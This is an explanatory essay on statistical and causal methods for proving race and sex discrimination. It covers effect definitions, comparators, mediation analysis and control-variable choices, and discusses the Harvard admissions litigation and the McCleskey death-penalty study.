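The first two steps and the point about values are persuasive, but the fourth step goes too far. A recruiter who reads "Jamal" at the top of a CV responds to what the name means to her, even if the rest of the CV is the same as Greg's. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) explains that researchers compare Greg with Jamal, and not Katie with Claire, because the first pair of names carries a racial history. The essay uses this against the causal view of discrimination, but the same point also shows that swapping the names tests more than a reaction to spelling.

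It is also a definite question whether a prosecutor would charge a black man arrested in Brownsville but not a white man arrested there. The answer may not capture everything that race does, but it would be useful to the black man's lawyer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that researchers present the choice of what to hold constant in such tests as a technical matter, when it depends on a view about which people deserve the same treatment. They do not claim that the tests are impossible.

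### One component at a time

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race has many parts and propose studying those parts. Researchers cannot assign race, but they can assign a name, an accent or an address. Studying one of these parts makes the hypothetical precise and often matches the complaint. For example, if a landlord turns callers away as soon as he hears them speak, the relevant effect is that of accent.

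Kohler-Hausmann replies that one stick in the bundle, such as a name, may have a different effect when separated from the others. Suppose that a recruiter interviews 10 percent of applicants who have both a typically black name and an address in a mainly black district, and 30 percent of everyone else. A typically black name then lowers the interview rate by 20 percentage points for applicants from the black district and makes no difference for the rest. The average effect depends on how many applicants from each district the researcher includes. If she gives every fictitious applicant an address in a white suburb, she will find no discrimination.

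This is a warning about how to design and report a study. It does not show that the effects of single components are meaningless, but someone has to decide which combinations of features count and how much each counts.

### A family of race effects

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race*, makes that decision explicit. He argues that both sides assume, unnecessarily, that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. In his framework, the effect compares how the same decision-maker would respond to two files, one for a black person and one for a white person. The files' other contents may be the same or different.

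Let m(a, v) be the share of prosecutors who would bring charges on a file with race a (1 for black, 0 for white) and other contents v, such as the place of arrest. At one end of Leavitt's family is the all-else-equal effect,

Σ [m(1, v) − m(0, v)] × w(v)

where the sum runs over all possible contents and w(v) is the weight given to each. Every comparison is between two files with the same contents. At the other end is the within-race effect,

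Σ m(1, v) × w₁(v) − Σ m(0, v) × w₀(v)

where w₁ reflects how common each kind of file is among black arrestees and w₀ how common it is among white arrestees. This allows a comparison between a black man arrested in Brownsville and a white man arrested on the rich and largely white Upper East Side.

Suppose that prosecutors charge 60 percent of people arrested in Brownsville and 40 percent of people arrested on the Upper East Side, whatever their race. If 80 percent of the black arrestees and 20 percent of the white ones come from Brownsville, prosecutors charge 56 percent of black arrestees and 44 percent of white arrestees. The all-else-equal effect is zero, and the within-race effect is 12 percentage points.

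Mixed effects fall between the two ends, with some things held constant and others allowed to vary with race. In a study of police violence, a researcher might hold constant whether the civilian was openly carrying a weapon, because that can justify force, and let dress and neighbourhood vary, because they cannot justify force.

Leavitt shows that one randomised experiment can estimate every effect in the family. Each prosecutor must have the same chance as the others of receiving each kind of file, and the experiment must include every kind of file that has weight in the chosen effect. Files for black arrestees may come from Brownsville more often than files for white arrestees do, because the analyst can reweight the results afterwards. People use the word "confounding" both for this difference between the files and for harsher prosecutors receiving more of the black arrestees' files. Theуneven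 assignment of prosecutors makes the estimate wrong, whereas the difference in neighbourhood means the researcher has to choose which effect she wants.

### One campaign experiment, two findings

Leavitt applies this to an experiment by Zárate and colleagues, who asked Hispanic adults in the United States to rate an imaginary politician. Some read about Josh Martin, described as white, and others about Josué Martínez, described as Latino. They then heard a speech that was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version.

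For the two Spanish versions, Leavitt took his weights from real candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018. The ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Rating with American accent | Rating with native accent | Real candidates with American accent | Real candidates with native accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 | 96% | 4% |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 17% | 83% |

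With the accent held constant, the candidate's ethnicity makes almost no difference. The all-else-equal effect is −0.01 (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03). The within-race effect, which mostly compares a Hispanic candidate with a native accent to an Anglo candidate with an American accent, is 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do prefer Hispanic candidates if being Hispanic includes speaking native Spanish, and that otherwise the Spanish versions show no such preference.

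A sceptic would say that these voters like native Spanish regardless of who speaks it. The table also supports that view, since the Anglo candidate with a native accent got the highest rating. Both descriptions fit all the numbers, but they differ in whether a preference for an accent counts as a preference for an ethnic group.

The disagreement would matter in court. The within-race effect is causal in the sense that the same people would respond differently to the two typical candidates, but it does not show that ethnicity was among their reasons. For the firm that picked 42 conservatives and 18 liberals without learning their politics, the effect of politics is zero if all else is held equal. If each group keeps its own mix of rich and poor families, the effect is 24 percentage points, which could support a claim of indirect discrimination but not of direct discrimination.

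### Two kinds of comparator

Lawyers compare a claimant with another person, called the comparator. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. A *ceteris paribus* comparator is identical to the claimant apart from the protected attribute. A *mutatis mutandis* comparator is the person the claimant would have been if that attribute were different, with everything else that would have changed as a result.

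In their example, a university grants tenure, a permanent post, based only on publications. Clara and Mike have each published 12 papers and neither gets tenure, so Clara has no case by the *ceteris paribus* standard. But Clara is a mother, and research on academics shows that parenthood reduces women's output more than men's. If motherhood reduced her output by six papers, then as a man she would have had 18, like Vincent, who got tenure.

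A *mutatis mutandis* comparator can give a different answer from Leavitt's within-race effect, though the two may sound alike. Leavitt compares typical members of two groups, regardless of why the groups differ. To find the man Clara would have been, an analyst needs a causal model of how sex affects publications. In the example of the conservatives and liberals, the within-group effect is 24 percentage points whether family wealth shapes politics or politics shapes wealth. The average effect under the *mutatis mutandis* comparison is zero in the first case and 24 points in the second.

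American courts mostly compare the plaintiff with an otherwise identical person of another race or sex. The test in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, as quoted in Phenomenal World, was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". In *Comcast*, the Supreme Court asked "what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white?" Dembroff and colleagues quote this question as an example of the test they reject, but read literally, it leaves open whether anything else about the plaintiff would change too.

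For direct claims, the identical person is usually the better comparator because it isolates what the employer did. The university would have refused a man with 12 papers, and it did not decide who looks after Clara's children. Alvarez and Ruggieri claim only that choosing Mike is a choice, not that Vincent is the right comparator. Clara has a more promising indirect claim, that counting papers puts women at a disadvantage. For that claim, comparing her with Vincent helps explain how the disadvantage arises, and the university would have to justify judging people by the number of papers alone.

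### What an expert has to state

An expert who reports "the effect of race" should first say whose race they mean. It is usually the applicant's, but a lender might refuse a white applicant because most of her neighbours are black, in which case the relevant race is the neighbours'.

A definition of race must also specify whose perception counts, because the race recorded in an applicant's personnel file may differ from the race the recruiter perceived. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2022) cites a study of first names by Gaddis. Birth records listed about 80 percent of children named Bria as black, and the same share of those named Tamika. Yet close to 90 percent of the people surveyed associated Tamika with being black, and fewer than 30 percent did so for Bria, whose mothers were much more likely to have been to college. An employer who discriminates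 against black applicants may therefore not recognize a black applicant named Bria as black.

Even an explicit label may not determine which ethnicity people perceive. In the campaign experiment, 35 percent of respondents thought the Anglo candidate was Hispanic after hearing him speak Spanish with a native accent, compared with 8 percent when he spoke only English. Leavitt therefore estimated the effect of perceived ethnicity by dividing the effect of the name and label on ratings by their effect on respondents' perceptions. This gave a preference of 0.14 for the candidate perceived as Hispanic in the English speech and no detectable preference in the Spanish versions. The method is valid only if the name and label did not affect the ratings of respondents whose perception of the candidate's ethnicity stayed the same. Where possible, an expert should measure perceptions among the people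 who made the decisions, or at least among people like them.

The starting point needs to be a date or an event, such as when the recruiter opened the application or the officer first saw the driver. It should be early enough to include every decision the defendant is responsible for. If a company wrote the job advertisement, screened the CVs and held the interviews, an analysis that begins with the interviews leaves out the advertisement and the screening.

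Finally, the expert has to list what she holds constant and give a reason for each item. Holding more constant does not necessarily make the comparison fairer. Rose points out that people may see less of a racial difference between Emily and Latisha if both have top mathematics degrees from Harvard, so controlling for education may shrink a gap partly by reducing the perceived racial difference. Leavitt suggests either reporting several effects or choosing one and defending it. In a direct claim, the expert should normally lead with a comparison that holds constant the qualifications the employer was entitled to consider, and report the within-race effect separately, as evidence about the employer's practices.

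## Choosing which differences to hold constant

Controlling for a variable means comparing only people who have the same value of it, or making a statistical adjustment that approximates this comparison. Opposing experts often start from the same records, but whether there seems to be any discrimination can depend on which variables they control for.

The firm hired 310 of 1,000 men and 190 of 1,000 women. Suppose that 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women hold a trade certificate.

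| Applicants | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| With the certificate | 270 of 600 (45%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Without the certificate | 40 of 400 (10%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| All | 310 of 1,000 (31%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |

Two experts can both do the arithmetic correctly and report different gaps. An expert who ignores the certificate will report a gap of 12 percentage points, while one who controls for it will report 5 points, because women do 5 points worse than men both with the certificate and without it.

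### Splitting the 12 points

If sex affects who gets the certificate, perhaps because the courses recruit mostly boys, then the certificate is a mediator. Let Y(a, m) be the decision an applicant would get with sex a (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) and certificate status m, and let M(a) be the certificate status the applicant would have with sex a. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), a study of credit decisions, defines the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) as

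NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

where E means the average over all applicants. The direct effect changes everyone from a man to a woman but leaves them the certificates they would have had as men. The indirect effect keeps everyone a woman and changes only the certificates, from those they would have had as men to those they would have had as women. The two add up to the total effect because the term they share cancels out.

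Calculating them requires a figure that appears nowhere in the firm's records, the share of women it would hire if women held the certificate as often as men do. That is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%. So

NDE = 26 − 31 = −5 points

NIE = 19 − 26 = −7 points

and women lose 5 points directly and 7 through the certificate. For 1,000 female applicants, that is 50 jobs and 70 jobs.

The split is this simple only because the firm penalises women equally with and without the certificate. A second firm might hire 10 percent of applicants without a certificate, whatever their sex, but 45 percent of certified men and 32.5 percent of certified women. It would also hire 310 men and 190 women. Its direct effect would be 7.5 points if women held certificates at the men's rate, but only 5 points at their own lower rate, because sex would affect hiring only among certificate holders.

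Binkyte and colleagues use the same direct effect but define the indirect effect by keeping everyone a man and giving them the certificates they would have had as women. For the first firm, the indirect effect is again 7 points. It is also 7 points for the second firm, but adding the direct effect of 7.5 gives 14.5 points, which is more than the gap of 12. An expert who splits a gap into direct and indirect effects should therefore say which definition of the indirect effect she used.

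### What the split assumes

The 26 percent figure is based on the assumption that women who lack the certificate would do as well with it as the women who already have it. That holds only if there is no confounding. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) lists two conditions: nothing unmeasured affects both the attribute and the outcome, and nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome.

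The condition on the mediator can easily fail. If training colleges admit most men but only exceptionally able women, the certified women will be more able, on average, than the certified men. A firm that hired on ability alone would then hire certified women at a higher rate, so a 5-point gap in the men's favour would understate how much the firm penalises women.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) adds that there must be no intermediate confounder, meaning a variable that the attribute influences and that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Experience in the trade could be one if fewer women have it and it helps people both earn the certificate and get hired. Measuring experience doesn't solve the problem, because controlling for it removes part of the effect of sex, and leaving it out makes the certificate look more useful than it is.

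Natural effects also combine two different worlds. Y(1, M(0)) is the decision about a woman who has the certificate status she would have had as a man, which nobody could ever observe for a particular applicant. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024), a study of the gender pay gap in western Germany, therefore uses interventional effects instead. In the hiring example, these replace each person's counterfactual certificate status with a random draw from a group's distribution. The analyst imagines giving certificates to women by lottery until 60 percent have one. The answers are still 5 and 7 points if there is no confounding, but the analyst no longer has to know which women would have earned a certificate as men.

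Causal decomposition does not change anyone's sex. It estimates how much of the gap would disappear if women held certificates at the men's rate (7 points) and how much would remain (5 points). *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* favours this approach because it is often nonsensical to imagine a person's group membership changing. The method also needs only one assumption about confounding, which concerns the mediator. However, the remaining 5 points are just a gap that the certificate does not account for, so to win a direct claim, a woman must still show that her sex explains them.

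### Whether the seven points count

If the firm is hiring electricians and the certificate shows that they can wire a building safely, the firm has a good defence for the 7 points. The other 5 points would still be evidence for a direct claim, because the firm hired women at a lower rate than men with the same certificate status. If the firm is hiring receptionists, the certificate is irrelevant to the job, and the 7 points could support an indirect claim. The figures are the same in both cases, so the court has to decide whether the job requires the certificate from evidence about the work.

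Who awards the certificate also matters. If a firm runs the course itself and its trainers favour men, it cannot fairly treat women's results as something they brought to the firm.

Binkyte and colleagues divide mediators into explaining variables, which can justify a disparity, and proxies, which cannot. In their example, political belief affects both how much community service applicants have done and where they live. They think an employer may defend preferring people with a record of service, but not preferring certain addresses. They also consider a path with several mediators justified if at least one of them is an explaining variable. This seems too generous. If people who volunteer tend to live near community centres and the employer prefers applicants from those streets, the path counts as justified because it runs through community service, but the employer still has no good reason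 to choose people by address.

Some fairness tests for algorithms require the same choice. Sargeant and Magnusson describe conditional statistical parity, which requires equal average predictions for people in different groups who share the same legitimate features. If the certificate counts as a legitimate feature, a model that recommends 45 percent of certified applicants and 10 percent of the rest, regardless of sex, passes the test. If no feature counts as legitimate, the test becomes ordinary demographic parity, and the same model fails because its recommendation rates for men and women differ by 7 percentage points.

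### Leaving out too much or putting in too much

Omitted-variable bias arises when an analyst omits a factor that influenced the decision and is correlated with the protected attribute. For example, a lender may consider payment histories that are missing from the analyst's data. If those histories differ between racial groups, a regression without them can make it look as if the lender discriminated by race when it did not.

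The opposite error is included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. It arises when an analyst controls for a factor that is biased or has no legitimate bearing on the decision. Ayres's example is the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. At North Carolina's graduation rates (34 percent for white men and 12 percent for black men), a company that promoted half of the men with diplomas and nobody else would promote 17 percent of the white men and 6 percent of the black men. But black and white men with the same diploma status would be promoted at the same rate. Controlling for the diploma would therefore remove the entire disparity from the results, even though the diploma requirement caused it.

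Controlling for a biased variable can also hide direct discrimination. If a manager takes five points off every woman's score and then decides by final score, an expert who controls for the final score will find no effect of sex, because men and women with the same final score get the same decision.

The right controls depend on the claim. In a direct discrimination claim, the expert wants to know what drove the decision, so she should generally control for any criterion the employer actually applied equally to both sexes, even an unreasonable one. In an indirect discrimination claim, she should control only for criteria the employer can justify. If a firm requires its receptionists to hold a wiring certificate, the certificate may belong in a regression testing whether the firm rejected female applicants because of their sex, but not in one testing whether its hiring rules put women at an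 unjustified disadvantage.

There are exceptions even in direct claims. American lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that a regression controlling for the borrower's neighbourhood would show no racial discrimination, although the lenders deliberately used neighbourhood to discriminate.

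### Risk-adjusted regression

Ayres suggested keeping a suspect variable in the regression but limiting its weight to what can be justified. In practice it is hard to say what the limit should be. Jung and colleagues propose to let the data set it. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, suits decisions that have a clear and measurable purpose, such as lending to people who will repay. It has three steps:

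1. Use all the available information, including race and sex, to estimate each person's chance of the outcome that matters, such as repaying the loan.
2. Compare the decisions on people from different groups who have the same estimated chance, and control for nothing else.
3. Check how far information missing from the records could change the result.

The second step fits the model

logit Pr(decision = 1) = θ(group) + g(μ)

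where μ is the estimated chance from the first step, g is a curve that lets decisions depend on it, and logit turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds. The number θ measures how much more or less often one group gets the decision than an equally risky (or equally qualified) reference group. A variable such as a postcode can affect the result only to the extent that it helps to predict the outcome.

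In the hiring example, suppose that among both men and women, 80 percent of applicants with the certificate and 50 percent of those without it would do the job well. Controlling for the chance of doing well is then the same as controlling for the certificate, and 5 points of the gap remain. If instead 65 percent would do well whether or not they have the certificate, everyone is equally qualified and all 12 points remain.

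An older method, the economist Gary Becker's outcome test, compares the results of decisions across groups. If black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may have held black applicants to a higher standard. But Jung and colleagues show how this test can mislead. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with at least a 90 percent chance of repaying. The low-risk white applicants have a 95 percent chance, the low-risk black applicants have a 99 percent chance, and everyone else has a 50 percent chance. Black borrowers will repay more often even though the bank applied the same standard to everyone. Risk-adjusted regression avoids this error by comparing people who have the same chance of repaying.

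Jung and colleagues tried their method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for black and Hispanic people as for white people. Controlling for everything the officers had recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to about 1.2. But a frisk is meant to find weapons, and by the model's estimates 2.7 percent of the white people stopped were carrying one, compared with 1.5 percent of the black people. When Jung and colleagues controlled only for the estimated chance of finding a weapon, the disparities were much larger than 1.2.

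They also ran a simulation in which frisks never depended directly on race. A regression with all the controls correctly showed almost no racial gap, which is relevant to a claim of direct discrimination. But the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for black pedestrians as for equally risky white pedestrians, because the simulated officers, like the real ones, relied on circumstances that were poor guides to who had a weapon. That disparity is relevant to a claim of indirect discrimination.

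The method depends on an unbiased measure of the outcome. Whether someone has a weapon is a matter of fact, but a firm may measure good work by a supervisor's opinion. Suppose that 80 percent of certified applicants of either sex would do well, but supervisors would give good ratings to only 50 percent of the certified women. If 50 percent of the men without certificates would also get good ratings, the regression will treat those men and the certified women as equally qualified. Since the firm hires 40 percent of these women and 10 percent of these men, it will appear to favour women. Arrest records can similarly be a biased measure of crime, because they partly reflect where the police patrol.

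The outcome is also usually unknown for people the decision-maker turned down. The police find weapons only on people they frisk, so the estimates for everyone else assume that the officers had no useful information beyond what they wrote on the form. A suspicious answer to an officer's question could make that assumption false, so the method has a third step.

Jung and colleagues designed the test for claims of indirect discrimination, and it would be a mistake to use it as a defence to a direct claim. They include sex in the first step because leaving it out can distort the estimates. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. But the employer lost in *Manhart*, even though adjusting for each person's expected cost to the pension fund could make the higher charge for women look entirely justified.

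### The Harvard regressions

University admissions have no single outcome comparable to finding a weapon or repaying a loan. In 2014 Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to affirmative action, sued Harvard, alleging among other things that it intentionally discriminated against Asian American applicants. Both sides' economists used Harvard's records on more than 150,000 domestic applicants to the classes of 2014 to 2019. Peter Arcidiacono, the group's expert, found a penalty for being Asian American rather than white, while David Card, Harvard's expert, found no significant penalty. In her 2019 findings for the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, Judge Allison Burroughs attributed the disagreement to the experts' choices of which applicants to include and which variables to control for.

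| Choice | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Included |
| Recruited athletes, children of alumni and other favoured applicants | Left out | Included |
| Parents' occupation, intended career, interview with staff | Left out | Included |
| Six years of applicants | One combined model | A separate model for each year |
| Effect of race | May differ for disadvantaged applicants | Same for disadvantaged applicants and others |
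| Estimated effect of being Asian American | Negative and statistically significant | Slightly negative, not significant |

Harvard's admissions officers rated applicants on academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities. Asian Americans did better than white applicants on the academic and extracurricular ratings. But excluding recruited athletes, 22.6 percent of white applicants got one of the top two personal ratings, compared with 18 percent of Asian Americans. Alumni interviewers gave the two groups high personal ratings about equally often.

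Arcidiacono argued that race influenced the officers' personal ratings and that controlling for them would therefore hide part of the discrimination. Card replied that the rating contained information about character and leadership that no other variable captured. Both could be right, because the rating may reflect both bias and real differences in the applications. In that case, including it will understate the penalty and excluding it will overstate it, so Harvard's records could not show which model was better.

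Burroughs therefore examined what determined the personal rating. Arcidiacono estimated that an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8 percent chance of a high personal rating and would have had a 21.6 percent chance if race had no effect. Harvard offered no competing model of the rating, and Burroughs accepted that race and the rating were statistically related, but she doubted that bias among admissions officers explained most of the relationship. The model had no measure of what applicants wrote in their essays. Teachers and counsellors also wrote weaker recommendations for Asian Americans than for white students with the same academic rating, and Harvard was not responsible for those letters.

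Burroughs also relied on admissions officers' testimony that they had seen no discrimination. That is weak evidence about an effect of this size, because an officer reading files one at a time could hardly notice a difference of four high ratings per hundred applicants. She concluded that the disparity had not been "fully and satisfactorily explained" and that slight unconscious bias was possible, but in an American court that uncertainty counts against the claimant.

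Arcidiacono's analysis of Harvard admissions left out recruited athletes, children of alumni, children of staff and people on special interest lists kept by the admissions deans. They made up about 5 percent of applicants but about 30 percent of those admitted. Harvard accepted 43.6 percent of them and 5.5 percent of other applicants. Arcidiacono considered them atypical and agreed that Harvard had probably not discriminated against the Asian Americans among them.

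Burroughs preferred to include applicants with special status, such as recruited athletes, because they went through the same process and a model can control for their status. She also thought it unlikely that admissions officers with an unconscious bias would apply it only to ordinary applicants. But the effect might plausibly differ for athletes, because Harvard admitted about 88 percent of those it recruited, so a slightly lower personal rating would rarely keep one of them out. She was right that an expert can distort the results by excluding the applicants among whom discrimination appears smallest. However, a direct claim belongs to individuals, and treating athletes fairly does not justify treating an ordinary applicant unfairly. It would be best to report the results both with and without the applicants who have special status.

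Arcidiacono removed the favoured applicants from the data and Card controlled for their status, so neither model measures whether the preferences themselves disadvantaged Asian Americans, who were underrepresented among those applicants. Both choices were reasonable in a lawsuit about intentional discrimination, but in a claim that the preferences discriminated indirectly, either would be the same mistake as controlling for the diploma in *Griggs*.

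Burroughs called both models defensible. She chose Card's, added Arcidiacono's allowance for disadvantaged applicants, and considered the results with and without the personal rating. In both versions, Asian Americans' chance of admission was lower than that of comparable white applicants by well under one percentage point, and the difference was statistically significant only without the personal rating. She found the statistics inconclusive because they might show what had happened but not why. She ruled that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated, and an appeals court upheld her decision in 2020.

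Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom later reported that Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a rate 19 percent higher without the penalty. (Kinsler had also worked for Students for Fair Admissions on the case.) Controlling for the personal rating removed less than half of the penalty in their model, so the dispute was not only about that rating. The 19 percent figure looks much larger than Burroughs's fraction of a percentage point partly because it is a relative increase and hers is an absolute difference. When a university accepts about one applicant in 20, a 19 percent rise in the admission rate is about one percentage point, and even a penalty of half a point would reduce a group's admissions by about a tenth.

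In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard without resolving the economists' dispute. It held that the race-conscious admissions policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated equal protection, partly because they had no measurable objectives and no clear end point. Kettles and Yuan report in *Did Harvard Intentionally Discriminate?* that the majority opinion did not mention the claim of intentional discrimination against Asian Americans and left the trial court's finding on it in place.

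The Court did not need a regression to establish that race affected admissions. The universities did not dispute that they considered race, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Affirmative Action at Harvard* notes. Harvard's lawyer conceded at the hearing that race could be the deciding factor for some highly qualified applicants, and Burroughs had found that it was decisive for about 45 percent of the black and Hispanic students Harvard admitted. The justices had to decide only whether the universities could justify using race, and no choice of control variables would have answered that.

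## Estimating the effect of race or sex from past decisions

Among applicants with the same certificate status, the hiring firm's rate for women was 5 percentage points lower than its rate for men. An expert can call those 5 points the effect of sex only if three conditions hold:

- She has measured every other difference between the men and the women that influenced the firm.
- The records contain comparable men for each kind of female applicant.
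- Earlier discrimination did not affect who appears in the records.

If V stands for everything she has measured, her estimate is

Σ [P(Y=1|A=1, V=v) − P(Y=1|A=0, V=v)] × w(v)

which compares women with men at each value of V and averages the differences, using the weights w(v). One way to calculate it is matching. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, pair each woman with the most similar man and treat his outcome as the one she would have had as a man. At the men's rates, the firm would have hired 45 percent of the 400 women with the certificate and 10 percent of the 600 without it, or 240 women. It hired 190, so the estimated cost of being a woman is 50 jobs.

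Khademi and colleagues also assume that one person's outcome does not depend on anybody else's sex. This assumption fails if the firm has a fixed number of vacancies, because hiring one applicant means rejecting another. The 5 points then describe what would happen if a single woman had applied as a man, not if all 1,000 had.

### The Baldus study

The best-known attempt to meet these conditions concerned the death penalty. Warren McCleskey, a black man, took part in the armed robbery of a furniture shop in Atlanta in 1978, and a jury convicted him of murdering the white police officer who answered the alarm. He argued that he had been sentenced to death partly because of his race and his victim's. His main evidence was research by the law professor David Baldus and two colleagues on more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) gives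 their raw figures.

| Defendant | Victim | Prosecutor sought death | Sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 70% | 22% |
| White | White | 32% | 8% |
| White | Black | 19% | 3% |
| Black | Black | 15% | 1% |

Overall, 4 percent of black defendants and 7 percent of white defendants received a death sentence. The courts look harsher on white people in these totals because juries rarely imposed death for killing a black person, and the percentages imply that only about one black defendant in seven had a white victim.

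These figures do not account for what happened in each case. If more of the white victims died in robberies, for example, the robberies might explain the harsher sentences. Judge Forrester (1984), in *McCleskey v. Zant*, describes how Baldus and the statistician George Woodworth tried to adjust for such differences. Their larger data set covered about 2,500 people whom Georgia courts had convicted of murder or voluntary manslaughter. They took every death sentence and a random quarter of the other cases, added cases from places with too few, and weighted the results to match the whole state. Law students read the parole board's files and filled in a 42-page questionnaire on each case, with room for 595 items such as the defendant's record, the manner of the killing and the strength of the evidence.

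The manslaughter cases mattered because an earlier data set had covered only murder convictions, nearly all after a trial. If prosecutors were more willing to accept a manslaughter plea when the victim was black, that data set would have missed those cases.

Baldus used regression because he had too many facts about each killing to compare identical ones. Twelve yes-or-no facts allow 4,096 combinations, more than the number of defendants, and he had hundreds of facts. Regression estimates how much each fact contributes to the outcome by assuming that the contributions combine in a simple way.

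In a model that controlled for 39 nonracial variables, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The defendant's race made little difference, with an odds ratio of 1.1 for black defendants. The Supreme Court described the first result as 4.3 times "as likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If the chance of a death sentence were 1 percent with a black victim, it would be about 4 percent with a white victim. If it were 50 percent with a black victim, it would be 81 percent with a white victim, or only 1.6 times as likely.

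Baldus also used a model with 230 variables to sort the cases into eight levels of seriousness. Race made no difference in the most serious cases, because everybody agreed that they deserved death if any did. In the middle range, where juries and prosecutors had a real choice, 34.4 percent of the cases with white victims and 14.4 percent of those with black victims ended in a death sentence. Baldus placed McCleskey's case in this range.

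### The trial judge's objections

Forrester held that the study proved nothing of value to McCleskey. The Supreme Court later summarised his objections, some of which were much better than others.

His best objection was that the files left out things that prosecutors and juries knew. They often did not record whether the prosecutor had offered a plea bargain or whether a witness had credibility problems. If witnesses to the killings of black people tended to be less credible, a regression without that information would attribute the effect of weak evidence to race. The files also contained things that a jury may never have heard, since a parole officer wrote the summaries after the conviction.

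Forrester also criticised the treatment of unknown facts. If a file left it equally possible that a circumstance was present or absent, the students entered a "U", which the computer later converted to "absent". A killing that may have involved torture would count the same as one that certainly did not. A control variable with many such errors only partly removes the difference it is meant to remove.

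Another complaint was that the models were unstable. When the experts added 20 variables to the 230, the effect of race became much less statistically significant. The new variables may have explained part of the racial gap, or they may have overlapped so much with race, or with each other, that the model could no longer estimate the effect of race precisely. One can tell which by checking whether the estimate moved towards zero or only its margin of error grew.

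The weakest objection concerned prediction. The 230-variable model accounted for slightly less than half of the variance in sentencing (R² of 0.46 to 0.48). Forrester concluded that it did not predict the outcome in half of the cases. R² does not measure the share of cases predicted correctly, and a low value does not show that an estimate is biased. In the hiring example, sex and the certificate together account for about 18 percent of the variance in who gets a job. If everything else were luck, the estimated 5-point effect of sex would still be correct.

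### Why a valid study was not enough

The appeals court and the Supreme Court both assumed that the study was statistically valid but ruled against McCleskey, the Supreme Court by five votes to four. Justice Powell, writing for the majority, held that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. McCleskey had no evidence specific to them, and one of his own experts had testified that statistics could not determine whether race made the difference in a given case.

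The Court had accepted statistics as proof of intent in cases about jury selection and employment, but Powell gave several reasons for treating death sentences differently. A jury commission or an employer makes many decisions, so a pattern in them may reveal its policy. Baldus had combined the decisions of hundreds of separate juries, each of which could consider anything relevant about the defendant and the crime. An employer can also explain its figures, but courts cannot question jurors about their verdicts. Powell thought that prosecutors, too, should not have to defend choices they had made years before. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, the Court would require "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused that discretion.

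The point about separate juries is a good one, since an average over hundreds of juries cannot show which of them were biased. It is less convincing for prosecutors, because a single elected district attorney is responsible for the decisions in each county. (Powell replied that the figures for McCleskey's county covered too few cases to carry much weight.)

McCleskey's evidence of causation was stronger than the result of his case suggests. If the middle-range cases with white and black victims were comparable, at least 58 percent of the middle-range defendants sentenced to death for killing a white person (20 of every 34.4) would have escaped that sentence had the victim been black. For a typical defendant in that group, the victim's race would then more likely than not have been a but-for cause of the sentence. By contrast, each woman rejected by the manager who took five points off women's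 scores had only a one in eight chance of having lost a job because of the deduction. However, McCleskey may not have been typical, because his jury found two aggravating circumstances, the robbery and the killing of a police officer. Proof that race had affected the sentence also would not by itself have established a discriminatory purpose.

Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau later followed Baldus's cases to their conclusion. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, they found in 2019 that defendants convicted of killing white people were 17 times more likely to be executed. This figure compares overall execution rates, so it can't replace an estimate with controls. Baldus's closest figure is the raw ratio for death sentences, about 11 to 1, so appeals and clemency evidently did not remove the disparity.

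### *Bazemore* and the missing variables

A year before *McCleskey*, the U.S. Supreme Court had been much more tolerant of an incomplete regression in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural advice service had complained about their pay. Until 1965, the service had run a separate branch for black staff and paid them less. The federal government's expert compared black and white employees with the same education, length of service and job title, and found that the black employees earned an average of $331 less in 1974 and $395 less in 1975.

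The appeals court rejected this evidence because the regression did not include "all measurable variables" that might affect pay, such as differences between counties. All nine justices disagreed, holding that leaving out a variable normally makes a regression less persuasive but not inadmissible. The employees had to show only that discrimination was more likely than not, and they could combine the regression with other evidence. The Court added that some regressions might be too incomplete to be relevant.

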